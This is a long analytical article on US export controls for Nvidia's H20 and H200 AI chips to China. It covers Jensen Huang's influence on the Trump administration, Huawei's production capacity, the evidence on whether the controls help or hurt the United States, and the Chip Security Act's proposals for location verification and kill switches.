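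The government never gave a full legal defence of the 15% payment. The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said in August 2025 that the Commerce Department was still working out the legality and the mechanics. Officials could have argued that the payment was not a tax because the companies agreed to it, but that is hard to defend if a company cannot get a licence without agreeing. Nvidia told investors later that month that the government had published no regulation requiring the payment, and that a request for the payment might expose the company to lawsuits.

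For the H200, the government taxed imports instead of exports, which is legally much safer because Congress has given the president power over imports. A court might still object that this tariff falls mainly on exports. But the importers who pay it are the obvious plaintiffs, and they have little reason to challenge an arrangement that gives them access to China.

### Beijing's own controls

US permission alone did not produce sales. On 24 February 2026 David Peters, the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement, told a House committee that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Sacks had already said that China was "rejecting" the chip (Roy, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, 2026). The Chinese government wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, and reportedly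 approved some imports only if they did.

By May the US had approved ten Chinese buyers for the H200, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. In July Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin (2026), *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came in August, with Beijing approving them case by case. The US was thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland (James (2026), *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Nvidia still forecast no data centre revenue from China (Stan (2026), *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China*).

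Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, about 2% of its revenue. It had sold nearly twice as much to China in H20s alone in the quarter when the US government restricted them. The government's 25% share of the licensed sales would be at most $600 million. On 17 November, Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, announced that Nvidia was no longer shipping the products. She gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

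Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing to approve their import, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). That number is hard to reconcile with the $2.4 billion in Nvidia's accounts. At $25,000 each, roughly what the H100 sold for, $2.4 billion would pay for 96,000 chips, while 600,000 would cost $15 billion. Either the stockpile is smaller than reported or Nvidia had not yet counted most of it as revenue.

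Chinese companies wanted more H200s. One source said that a server with eight of them cost over 6 million yuan in mainland China by the end of October, about three times the price a year earlier. According to the same report, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, weaker chips that comply with the export rules, at a combined list price above $35 billion. If Nvidia delivers them, these orders will be worth far more to it than the H200 permission that Huang spent months seeking.

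### How Huang reached the president

Much of Huang's access to Trump is public. He was in Riyadh with Trump in May 2025, attended the state banquet at Windsor Castle during Trump's visit to Britain that September, and dined at the White House in November when the Saudi crown prince visited. Trump announced in October 2025 that he had called off a deployment of federal forces to San Francisco after calls from Huang and others. In March 2026 Trump named Huang to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which Sacks co-chaired.

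In a July 2025 speech, Trump said he had considered breaking up Nvidia before he learned what it did and got to know Huang.

Nvidia also donated $1 million to Trump's inauguration and contributed to his White House ballroom. Many other large technology companies did the same, so the donations may explain why Nvidia was welcome but not why it did better than others.

Huang's allies in government probably mattered more. Sacks publicly argued for selling chips to China, and the New York Times reported in July 2025, relying partly on unnamed sources, that he and Huang had worked to persuade Trump. Lutnick was a less dependable ally. He defended the H20 sales but held up chips for the UAE and reportedly opposed selling Blackwell chips to China.

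Most of what is known about Huang's private conversations with Trump comes from anonymous accounts and from the two men, who each have reasons to slant their accounts. Trump likes to present himself as a dealmaker. Huang told senators in December 2026 that the government sets policy and Nvidia's responsibility is to comply (Huang). That is legally true but leaves out his efforts to change the policy.

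### Influence, trade and the administration's own views

Trump's government eased its policy within five days of Huang's meetings with Trump in July, August and December 2025, which suggests that Huang influenced the decisions. But the meetings may not have caused the changes, since Huang saw Trump often and a president about to announce a chip decision would naturally talk to the man who sells the chips. In April, the government restricted the H20 within days of the Mar-a-Lago dinner. Huang also failed to get Blackwell into China (黃, 2026, *黃仁勳一走風向就變了！代理執行長證實：輝達H200停止銷往中國*).

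Trade with China is the main rival explanation, and Lutnick and Bessent both gave it on the record. Reuters also describes the H200 decision as following trade negotiations. But Beijing didn't act as if it had won a concession. It discouraged H20 purchases within weeks of the reversal and then held back the H200. The Financial Times reported in August 2025, citing unnamed sources, that Chinese negotiators were more interested in high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese companies need to build their own AI chips. Citing a trade deal also gives officials a convenient answer to the charge that they gave in to a company.

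A weaker version of the trade explanation is more convincing. Trump wanted calm relations with Beijing, and rare earths gave him a strong reason to avoid new restrictions. He may have been willing to sell chips for these reasons even if China had not asked for them. The same concern remained in November 2026, with the truce due to expire on 10 January, according to The Straits Times' *China warns Nvidia's Jensen Huang comeback doesn't end 'malicious' risks from US* (2026).

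The administration also had its own reasons to sell. Trump often uses government powers to bargain, and his administration took a stake in Intel the same month he announced the 15% share. Sacks believed that American companies should compete for the Chinese market. Nvidia made the same argument, and it is hard to know how much of his view Sacks took from Huang. AMD received the same terms with far less access to the president, which suggests that Trump's officials were following a general policy, though AMD may have benefited from Nvidia's lobbying.

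Senator Elizabeth Warren alleged at the December 2026 hearing that Huang's "friends in the Trump administration" stood to profit from the sales (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Trump holds between $11 million and $55 million of Nvidia stock, according to a Reuters review cited in China Money Network's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Intervention* (2026), though the White House says outside institutions manage it. No public evidence shows that the shares affected a chip decision.

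Huang's influence is easiest to see in the H20 reversal. In April the government warned that the chip could be used in supercomputers, but by July its officials were repeating Nvidia's argument for selling it. Trade talks gave them an occasion to change course, but they could have offered China many other concessions. The H200 decision looks more like a compromise. Huang asked for Blackwell, most of Trump's senior advisers reportedly opposed it, and the president allowed Nvidia to sell an older chip and charged for the permission. Huang probably sped up that decision, and perhaps it wouldn't have happened without him, but Beijing then decided how many chips Nvidia could deliver.

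## Nvidia's argument that chip controls harm the United States, and the evidence

Trump's officials defended selling the H20 and H200 to China with an argument Huang had been making in public, that withholding American chips hurts the United States more than it hurts China. Huawei's recent progress reportedly weighed heavily in the H200 decision, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports*. Huang's argument combines several claims, some with much better evidence than others.

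### The argument at its strongest

Huang and others who favour sales make five main claims:

- **Huawei gets a protected market.** On an earnings call in May 2025, Huang said China's AI market was worth $50 billion and was "effectively closed to US industry". Chinese customers who cannot buy from Nvidia buy from Huawei, which can spend the money on better chips. In remarks prepared for two House committees on 1 December 2026, he compared this to 5G, the mobile network technology in which Huawei became a leading supplier (EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026)).
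- **Lost sales mean less American research.** Designing a chip costs billions of dollars before the first one is sold, so each extra customer helps to pay for the next design.
- **Developers who leave do not come back.** Most AI developers program Nvidia's chips through its CUDA software. Their code needs rewriting to run on Huawei's chips, and once they have done that work they have less reason to return.
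- **China has enough computing power anyway.** In a July 2025 interview with CNN, Huang said China's military did not need Nvidia's chips because the country already had plenty of computing capacity.
- **The world should build on American technology.** Huang put this first among the principles in his statement to the Senate on 3 December 2026.

The claims about Huawei and about China's computing power are in tension, because China would not be a $50 billion market if it already had all the chips it needed.

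### How many chips Huawei can make

A protected market is worth more to Huawei if it can make enough chips to fill it. Epoch AI estimated its 2026 production by counting the memory available from each source, working out how many chips that memory could supply, and converting the total into H100-equivalents. Its median estimate is 1.5 million chips:

| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
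| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

These chips have the processing power of about 880,000 H100s. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's 2026 output to equal 23 million H100s, so Huawei's would be less than 4% of that, or as much as 6% within the uncertainty range.

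Only 16% of Huawei's chips use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. Chinese companies bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign memory before the United States restricted it in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei then has only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

Manufacturing also constrains Huawei, which relies increasingly on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. SMIC cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines and fits about half as many transistors into the same area as TSMC. It takes around eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend chip, compared with three months at TSMC for similar chips, according to JP Morgan estimates reported by Tom's Hardware. But SemiAnalysis judged in September 2025 that SMIC would soon have enough capacity to make millions of Ascend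 processors, which left memory as the tighter limit.

Forecasters have underestimated Huawei before. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) defended the controls by assuming that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, a figure it considered very aggressive. That was double the highest public estimate, and Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made that many. Huawei has also worked around part of the memory shortage by designing the 950PR to use slower memory. The gap remains because Nvidia has grown too. CFR's aggressive assumptions put Huawei at 4% of Nvidia's computing output in 2026, about the same as Epoch AI's estimate.

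Projections for 2030 are less certain. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s that year if Chinese memory production grows very quickly. That would be less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but at least 13 times Huawei's current output.

### Whether the protected market helps Huawei

Huang is right that Nvidia has lost the Chinese market. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had 90% of China's AI computing power before the controls. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia's market share had fallen below 60% in 2025, when Chinese companies delivered 1.65 million AI chips. Huang told senators in December 2026 that the share had gone from 95% to "practically zero" (IANS's *Huang says US should keep newest AI chips first* (2026)). TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) reported that Chinese chips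 were on track to take nearly 90% of the country's high-end market in 2026.

It is much harder to show that Nvidia's return would hurt Huawei soon. As long as memory supply limits Huawei's production, the company can probably sell every chip it makes, with or without Nvidia in the market. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, therefore argues that American chips would add to China's supply and do little to slow its domestic industry. Competition from Nvidia might still force Huawei to charge less, leaving it less money for research. And once Chinese memory makers catch up with demand, Nvidia could take sales from Huawei directly. Huang's claim is therefore weak for the next two years or so but stronger for the end of the decade.

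Huawei's low output mainly reflects the controls on chipmaking machines and memory, so it does not prove that banning chip sales works. The United States could keep those controls while selling China finished chips. That combination might do Huawei the most commercial damage, but it would immediately give Chinese AI developers more computing power.

The Chinese government also protects Huawei's market by holding back imports of Nvidia's H200. Nvidia took a $0.4 billion charge on the chip in the first half of fiscal 2027, according to EconoTimes. Beijing set up a national fund to invest in chipmaking in 2014 and made self-sufficiency in chips an industrial goal in 2015, long before the first controls on AI chips. It would almost certainly have pursued that goal even if Washington had never restricted Nvidia.

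The controls probably did make the policy easier to carry out. Companies such as Alibaba and Tencent preferred Nvidia's chips and had little commercial reason to help Huawei until the supply of those chips became unreliable. A similar pattern followed the earlier American sanctions on Huawei's telecoms business. ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank, argues that those sanctions backfired. It reports that Huawei's share of the world telecoms equipment market rose from 29% in early 2018 to 31% in 2024, while American suppliers lost more than $33 billion in sales to Huawei between 2021 and 2024.

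That record supports Huang's warning that sanctions may fail to stop a determined company. His comparison with 5G is weaker. Huawei already had most of that market share before the sanctions, and the United States had no large maker of mobile radio equipment for Huawei to displace, whereas Nvidia is far ahead in AI chips.

### Research spending without China

The claim about research has a sound basis in economics. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* explains that chip companies face huge upfront costs, so higher sales lower the cost of each chip and leave more money for research. It also cites a New York Fed report that found American firms affected by the controls were not replacing Chinese customers with new ones in allied countries.

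In *Decoupling Risks*, an ITIF study, Long (2025) modelled a hypothetical case in which American chip companies lose all their Chinese business at once. She estimated that this would cost them about $77 billion in sales in the first year, and concluded that the United States should keep chip controls to a minimum.

Long's estimate is best read as an upper limit, since it covers all semiconductors and existing controls affect only some of them. It also fits poorly with the claim that controls mainly benefit China. In her model, South Korean, European, Taiwanese and Japanese companies gain a combined $62 billion, while mainland Chinese companies gain only $9 billion. China would probably gain a larger share of lost AI chip sales, because allied countries have no real equivalent of Nvidia.

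Nvidia's accounts show no sign of the predicted harm so far. In the quarter that ended in October 2025, it sold almost no H20s but spent $4.7 billion on research and development, 39% more than a year earlier (NVIDIA). Research and development made up about four-fifths of its operating expenses that quarter. In the quarter that ended in July 2026, operating expenses were 54% higher than a year earlier (NVIDIA), although H200 sales to China were below 1% of data centre revenue.

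Nvidia also has ample cash for research. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the third quarter of fiscal 2027 alone. That is more than three times its total operating expenses in the previous quarter. Total revenue had doubled in a year, and Nvidia forecast a further rise to $130 billion, assuming no data centre computing sales to China.

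Nvidia can grow without China partly because it cannot make enough chips for its other customers. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) noted that when supply is short, Chinese orders compete with those of existing customers. Nvidia can then sell the chips it may not export to China to other buyers, and it loses little. The evidence for 2025 and 2026 therefore contradicts Nvidia's claim, but if demand elsewhere fell, losing China would hurt the company much more, and it might have to cut research.

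### Developers and Nvidia's software

Huang's claim about software is more persuasive over the long term. Nvidia's software has improved partly because leading AI companies push its chips to their limits and find faults and bottlenecks. Nvidia fixes these and uses what it learns in its next design. Epoch AI argues that Chinese labs could do the same for Huawei's rival software, CANN. They have more reason to try when Nvidia's chips are scarce.

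This has not got very far. Huawei released CANN in 2018, and Epoch AI still considers it years behind CUDA. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. Chinese chips compete better at running finished models than at training them, according to Tom's Hardware, and Epoch AI's figures suggest why. Epoch AI assumes that the Ascend 950DT costs about $20,000, half the price of Nvidia's B300. For each dollar, the two chips would then offer the same memory bandwidth, which matters most for generating text, but the B300 would offer 3.4 times as much processing power.

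DeepSeek's experience also shows that developers can return to Nvidia's chips. Anthropic runs its models on chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia, so a well-staffed laboratory does not have to commit to one supplier permanently. The risk of becoming dependent on one supplier is greater for the thousands of smaller companies that build on whatever the large Chinese clouds provide.

Selling China more chips may not prevent any of this. Beijing can keep pushing companies towards Huawei while it lets in enough Nvidia hardware to cover the shortage. American sales would then help China's AI companies through the years when Huawei's software is worst, but wouldn't keep them on CUDA afterwards.

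### Whether China already has enough

Chinese developers contradict Huang on this point. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote much of its own to research.

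Prices also point to a shortage. After China blocked H200 imports, a black-market server with eight of the chips cost about $330,000, or 50% more than Nvidia's list price for China, according to Tom's Hardware. TechInsights estimated that Chinese demand for the H200 would be $40 billion to $50 billion if supply were unlimited.

Chinese companies trained many of their best-known models on American hardware, including DeepSeek's V3 and Tencent's Hunyuan-Large. Senator Tim Scott said at the December hearing that Chinese developers had reportedly also used the internet to access advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix). But Zhipu, a Beijing company, said in January 2026 that it had trained its image generator, GLM-Image, entirely on Huawei hardware. So training on Chinese chips is possible, but laboratories with a choice have mostly preferred Nvidia.

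Huang's claim is more defensible if it covers only military use. An army needs relatively few chips to run a finished model, and export controls are unlikely to deprive China of those. But the models come from commercial laboratories. Scholars have documented dozens of Chinese military tenders for tools built on DeepSeek's models, according to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*. Huang once said he was certain that China was not using American chips to train its weapons. He gave no such assurance when House members questioned him in December 2026, CBS News reported in *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026).

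### What H200 exports would add

A rough calculation shows how much difference H200 sales could make. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total:

660,000 × 3 ≈ 2 million H100-equivalents

An H200 has the same processing power as an H100, so it counts as one H100-equivalent. IAPS estimates that the January 2026 rule would allow China to buy up to 890,000 H200s. The reported Hong Kong stockpile is 600,000. Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the quarter to October 2026 would equal roughly 87,000 at about $27,500 each, the list price that Tom's Hardware's figures imply.

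| H200s exported | Addition to China's end-2025 total | Compared with Huawei's 2026 output |
|---|---|---|
| 87,000 (one quarter's licensed sales) | 4% | 10% |
| 600,000 (reported Hong Kong stockpile) | 30% | 68% |
| 890,000 (maximum under the rule) | 45% | 101% |

Maximum sales would increase what China had at the end of 2025 by almost half and exceed a year of Huawei's production. Actual sales have added far less, mostly because of the Chinese government.

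The starting total is very uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% range for smuggling runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, which would put the effect of 890,000 H200s between about 30% and 55%. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* urged the US government to start monitoring cloud companies because its own estimate varied so much.

Earlier studies in the debate reached much higher numbers. IAPS calculates that 890,000 H200s would raise China's processing power by over 250% from its projected 2026 baseline. That implies a baseline of at most about 350,000 H100-equivalents, which must be new supply for the year rather than everything China owns. IFP estimated that the rule could permit up to one million chips, with about four times the computing power of the chips China could manufacture in 2026. Both figures imply far lower Chinese production than Epoch AI's 880,000 for Huawei alone.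 Part of the difference may be that Epoch AI includes chips with foreign memory, which Huawei cannot count on in later years. If Epoch AI is right, the effect of H200 sales would still be very large, but they would double China's new supply rather than quadruple it.

National totals may not show how much the chips would help a single laboratory. IAPS estimates that 280,000 H200s would bring DeepSeek's computing power up to that of Colossus 2, the data centre of Elon Musk's xAI, as it stood in March 2026. The H200's age would not be much of an obstacle. IFP finds that Chinese laboratories could match American training supercomputers using Hopper chips, the H200's generation, at about 50% extra cost, some of which the state would probably cover.

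The best argument against Huang's position is that China would get the extra computing power at once, while the benefits he describes would come years later and depend on Beijing letting Chinese companies stay with Nvidia. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposes selling China powerful chips for similar reasons. Even some opponents of the controls accept that they cause delay. Chen Jing, a Chinese technology analyst, said they may hold up China's access to certain chips but only give Washington more time, according to *Washington uses Nvidia's Huang as political leverage to expand tech restrictions* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

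That time is very valuable if the next few years decide which country leads in AI, and Huawei's position in 2032 would then matter little. If the competition lasts for decades, Huang's worry about a strong Chinese chip industry deserves more weight.

### Selling to the rest of the world

Huang wants the world to build on American technology, which is a better argument for selling chips to Brazil or India than to China. Huawei still has few chips to spare for export. If that changes as its production grows, the United States can keep customers like Brazil and India by supplying them generously while still refusing to sell to China.

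### The retreat to older generations

Huang wanted to sell Blackwell chips to China in 2025, but his position had narrowed by December 2026. He told senators that American companies should get each new generation first and that older chips should "compete around the world". When Senator Katie Britt asked whether that meant selling to China, he said it was "more nuanced than that" (IANS). Senator Jim Banks asked why Nvidia had reportedly spent $5 million lobbying against his bill to put American customers first, and Huang said he did not know its details.

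In his written statement to the Senate, he also left out the warning about Huawei's protected market that he had given the House two days earlier. He wrote only that he knew China wanted the most sophisticated chips.

The new position may be a smaller concession than it seems. Cloud companies were receiving systems with Rubin, Blackwell's successor, by November 2026. Blackwell is therefore now an older generation too, although it is well above the ceiling in the January rule. Huang did not say how old a chip should be before China can buy it. Senator Bernie Moreno suggested letting the Pentagon decide, and Huang replied that he would follow whatever policy the government set.

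## May 2025 to December 2026: location verification, kill switches and the Chip Security Act

An export licence names a buyer and a country, but nothing in an ordinary chip shows whether it is still in that country. In May 2025 members of Congress proposed the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to check a chip's location. The chip industry opposes the bill, partly because companies fear that tracking will lead to remote kill switches.

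Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Senate version on 8 May. A bipartisan group of eight House members introduced the House version a week later, as Nellis reported for Reuters. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who led the House effort, is a former particle physicist who has designed several chips. He said the technology to track chips was readily available and that Nvidia's chips already contained much of it, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. Independent experts Reuters interviewed agreed.

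### How a timed signal shows that a chip is nearby

The best-known method measures how long a message takes to reach a chip and come back:

1. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and returns the result.
3. The server checks the signature, which shows which chip replied.
4. The server measures how long the exchange took.

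The number is new each time, so nobody can prepare a reply in advance. The delay sets a maximum distance because no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the message had an average of 5 milliseconds for each direction, so the chip can be no further away than:

5 × 300 = 1,500 km

Light travels through glass fibre at about two-thirds of that speed, so if the message went through ordinary internet cables the limit is:

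5 × 200 = 1,000 km

A cautious inspector would use 1,500 km, since a smuggler could send the message partly by radio, which is faster than fibre. The chip is usually much closer than either figure, because cables take indirect routes and signing takes time.

Whether 10 milliseconds is good enough depends on the server's distance from China. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province to Singapore, is nearly 2,000 km away, so a chip that responds to a Singapore server within 10 milliseconds cannot be in China. Hanoi is less than 200 km from the Chinese border, so a response to a server there would have to arrive within about a millisecond to rule China out.

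The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, published by a group that campaigns for the bill, puts the method's accuracy at about 50 miles, or 80 km. With a single server, that would require a very fast reply:

2 × 80 ÷ 200 = 0.8 milliseconds

The chip would also have to sign the number within that time, and the server would have to be within 50 miles. Export controls rarely require such precision, because enforcing them mostly depends on knowing which country the chip is in.

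### What the method cannot show, and what it needs

A fast reply can confirm that a chip is nearby, because no signal travels faster than light. Distance is only one possible cause of a slow reply, which could also result from a busy network, an overloaded machine or a deliberate pause by the operator. Most smuggled chips would probably stop replying, so a regulator has to decide how many missed checks justify an investigation.

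A smuggler can't make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be in Singapore by forwarding messages to it from a computer in Singapore, because forwarding adds delay. But if the smuggler can extract the chip's secret key and copy it to the Singapore computer, that computer can reply promptly for a chip more than 2,500 km away. The keys therefore have to withstand attack by people who own the chip and have plenty of time to take it apart.

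The servers need protection as well, since anyone who controlled one could report false times. The operator also has to install the software and let the chips communicate with the outside world, which some secure data centres never allow.

Much of the technology already exists. Recent Nvidia chips can prove to a distant computer which software and settings they are running, a feature called remote attestation. Nvidia sells it to customers who want to process sensitive data on rented machines. Foster planned to build on such features by sending chips cryptographic challenges, according to S&P Global's *An Illinois Lawmaker's Plan to Block Global Chip Smuggling* (2025). Alphabet, Google's parent company, reportedly uses something similar to track its own AI chips across its data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.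 But Alphabet has an easier task because it runs the data centres itself and doesn't have to guard against an operator trying to deceive it.

Doing any of this would be very hard without Nvidia's cooperation, because Nvidia designs the hardware that holds the keys and can match each key to a chip it has sold.

### Location checks, usage reports, geofences and kill switches

The public argument often treats four measures as one.

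| Measure | What it does | Can it stop the chip? |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | Confirms roughly where a chip is | No |
| Usage reporting | Sends out information about a chip's activity, such as its power use or the kind of job it is running | No |
| Geofencing | Makes a chip slow down or stop outside an approved area | Yes, automatically |
| Kill switch | Lets someone other than the owner disable a chip remotely | Yes, on command |

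A location check does nothing about remote access, because a chip that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia is still where it should be.

The four measures are easy to confuse because one can be a step towards another. A geofence, for example, needs some way to establish the chip's location. In May 2025 Foster also wanted rules to prevent chips from booting up without a proper licence. That is close to a kill switch, because whoever issues the licences could disable a chip by refusing to renew its licence. The bill left this out, but in November 2026 Foster said he would introduce stricter legislation in the new year, under which advanced GPUs would need a licence to operate.

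### What the first version required

The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require exporters to equip advanced chips with "chip security mechanisms that implement location verification". The bill would allow any technique that was "feasible and appropriate" at enactment. Companies with export licences would have to tell BIS if they obtained credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had the wrong user or had been tampered with.

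The same bill told Commerce to study further measures within a year and then require any it found appropriate. The study had to cover "workload verification methods", which check what a chip is computing, and "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. The second phrase is broad enough to include a kill switch. Cotton's bill did not require one, but it would have let Commerce impose one later without another vote in Congress.

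### China's questions about the H20, and Nvidia's reply

At the end of July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, announced that it was investigating Nvidia over concerns that the H20 chip might have features for tracking its location or shutting it down. The timing was bad for Nvidia because the Trump administration had just agreed to let it sell the H20 in China again.

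Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips* reported that Nvidia replied publicly within days, writing that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". Nvidia argued that a backdoor (a hidden way into a system) built for the government would eventually let hackers in. It compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. It also cited the Clipper Chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s that gave the government a way to decode private calls. Nvidia wrote that the device had security flaws and damaged confidence in American equipment.

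The post was suited to both Chinese customers, who wanted to hear that Washington could not turn off their chips, and American legislators, who were considering a bill that might lead to kill switches. But the post attacked something the Chip Security Act did not require. The U.S. House's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), dated 15 July, had already added a clause saying that the bill did not direct Commerce to require a kill switch or geofencing.

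Nvidia left room to accept tracking. Some people had cited the "find my phone" feature on smartphones as a model, and Nvidia replied that "optional software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors". Four months later, it announced such a feature for its own chips.

### How the bill changed by June 2026

The July 2025 draft also doubled the main deadline to a year and let companies use inspections or certifications instead of timed signals. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) announced on 26 March that the committee had approved the bill. The vote was 42–0, according to *UNANIMOUS*, published by Rep. Bill Huizenga's office. Huizenga, a Michigan Republican and the bill's lead House sponsor, said it had benefited from the administration's technical help and from industry feedback.

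In June Huizenga proposed a revised text, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House, 2026), as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The revised text differs a good deal from Cotton's original.

| | May 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the check | To verify a chip's location | To verify whether someone has illegally diverted a chip |
| Deadline for the requirement | 180 days | One year, with a study of feasibility and cost first |
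| Accepted methods | Feasible techniques, none named | Inspections, company attestations, timed signals, or others that Commerce accepts |
| Kill switches and geofencing | Not mentioned, but Commerce must study ways to modify smuggled chips | The bill does not direct Commerce to require them |
| Changes to hardware | Not ruled out | The bill does not direct Commerce to require them for location checks |
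| Waiver | None | Possible if foreign competition makes the rules too damaging, with notice to Congress |

Under the June text, an exporter could comply without electronic tracking, through "periodic on-site audits or inventories", in which someone visits the data centre and counts the chips. An attestation is a formal statement by an American company, or another company that Commerce considers reliable, that it can account for every chip. An American company must also certify that it keeps continuous control over the chips' operation, repair and disposal. Amazon or Microsoft could probably do this for their own data centres abroad. Since the big American cloud companies own most of the world's AI computing power, attestations might cover a large share of exported chips.

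Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies. It might accept a statement from Microsoft in Germany but require a small Malaysian cloud company to verify its chips' location with timed signals. That would be sensible, because a large company has more to lose by lying and the Malaysian company is in a region that smugglers have used. The requirement would also cover licensed H200s in China, where regulators have already objected to tracking.

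Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that "periodic" inspections may be predictable, so an operator could hide evidence before the inspectors arrive. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but the point is right, and Commerce could address it by requiring surprise visits. Rehman also objects to the long deadlines. Under the June text, Commerce could take two years to study stronger measures and another two to impose them.

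Huizenga's amendment also requires reliable verification only as far as is consistent with Commerce's own recommendations, whereas the committee's version, as Rehman quotes it, required it "to the maximum extent practicable". A Commerce Secretary who disliked the policy could keep the requirement minimal by recommending very little.

One change in the June text improved the bill. The original required exporters to report credible information that a chip had moved, but a chip that does not respond to checks provides no such information. The new text lets Commerce require a report whenever a check fails to confirm that a chip has stayed out of a forbidden country, after a reasonable time for repairs. This suits a method that can confirm a chip is nearby but cannot prove it is far away.

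Supporters overstate the bill's protection against kill switches. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says the bill "explicitly forbids" them. The text says only that nothing in it may be read as directing Commerce to require "a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". That does not bar Commerce from requiring a kill switch, and the same clause preserves BIS's other enforcement powers. A future administration might try to use those powers to require one, though it would probably face a lawsuit. If Congress wants a ban, it could write that Commerce may not impose a kill switch.

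The Chip Security Act was still not law in early December 2026. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for adding a group of chip bills to the defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

### Nvidia's own tracking software

In December 2025 Nvidia said it had developed software that could indicate which country a chip was in. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking* (2025) reported that the company had already demonstrated it privately. Customers choose whether to install the software, which was to be available first for Blackwell chips. It collects data on the health and integrity of each GPU, keeps an inventory, and displays the results on a website that Nvidia hosts. Nvidia repeated that its GPUs had no feature that would let Nvidia or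 anyone else disable them remotely.

The product, Fleet Intelligence, is useful to an honest company that owns thousands of chips and wants to know if some have gone missing. It does little against smuggling because it is optional and a smuggler will not install it. Nvidia would not elaborate on whether the technology could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

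In late November 2026, Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for neoclouds based outside the United States, which must now use it to prove where their GPUs are (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*). Because these customers have to report, a failure to do so is now a warning sign. Nvidia's decision also makes it harder for the industry to argue that location checks are impractical, at least for this group of customers.

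### Whether the checks are feasible

Nvidia's trade association, the Semiconductor Industry Association, had taken a very different position earlier in the year. In the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), issued on 3 March, its president, John Neuffer, opposed "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" and said that rushing to require complex and costly features could damage trust in American chips. In a joint letter, CCIA and other industry groups asked Congress to have the industry and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government laboratory, evaluate the technology before requiring it by law.

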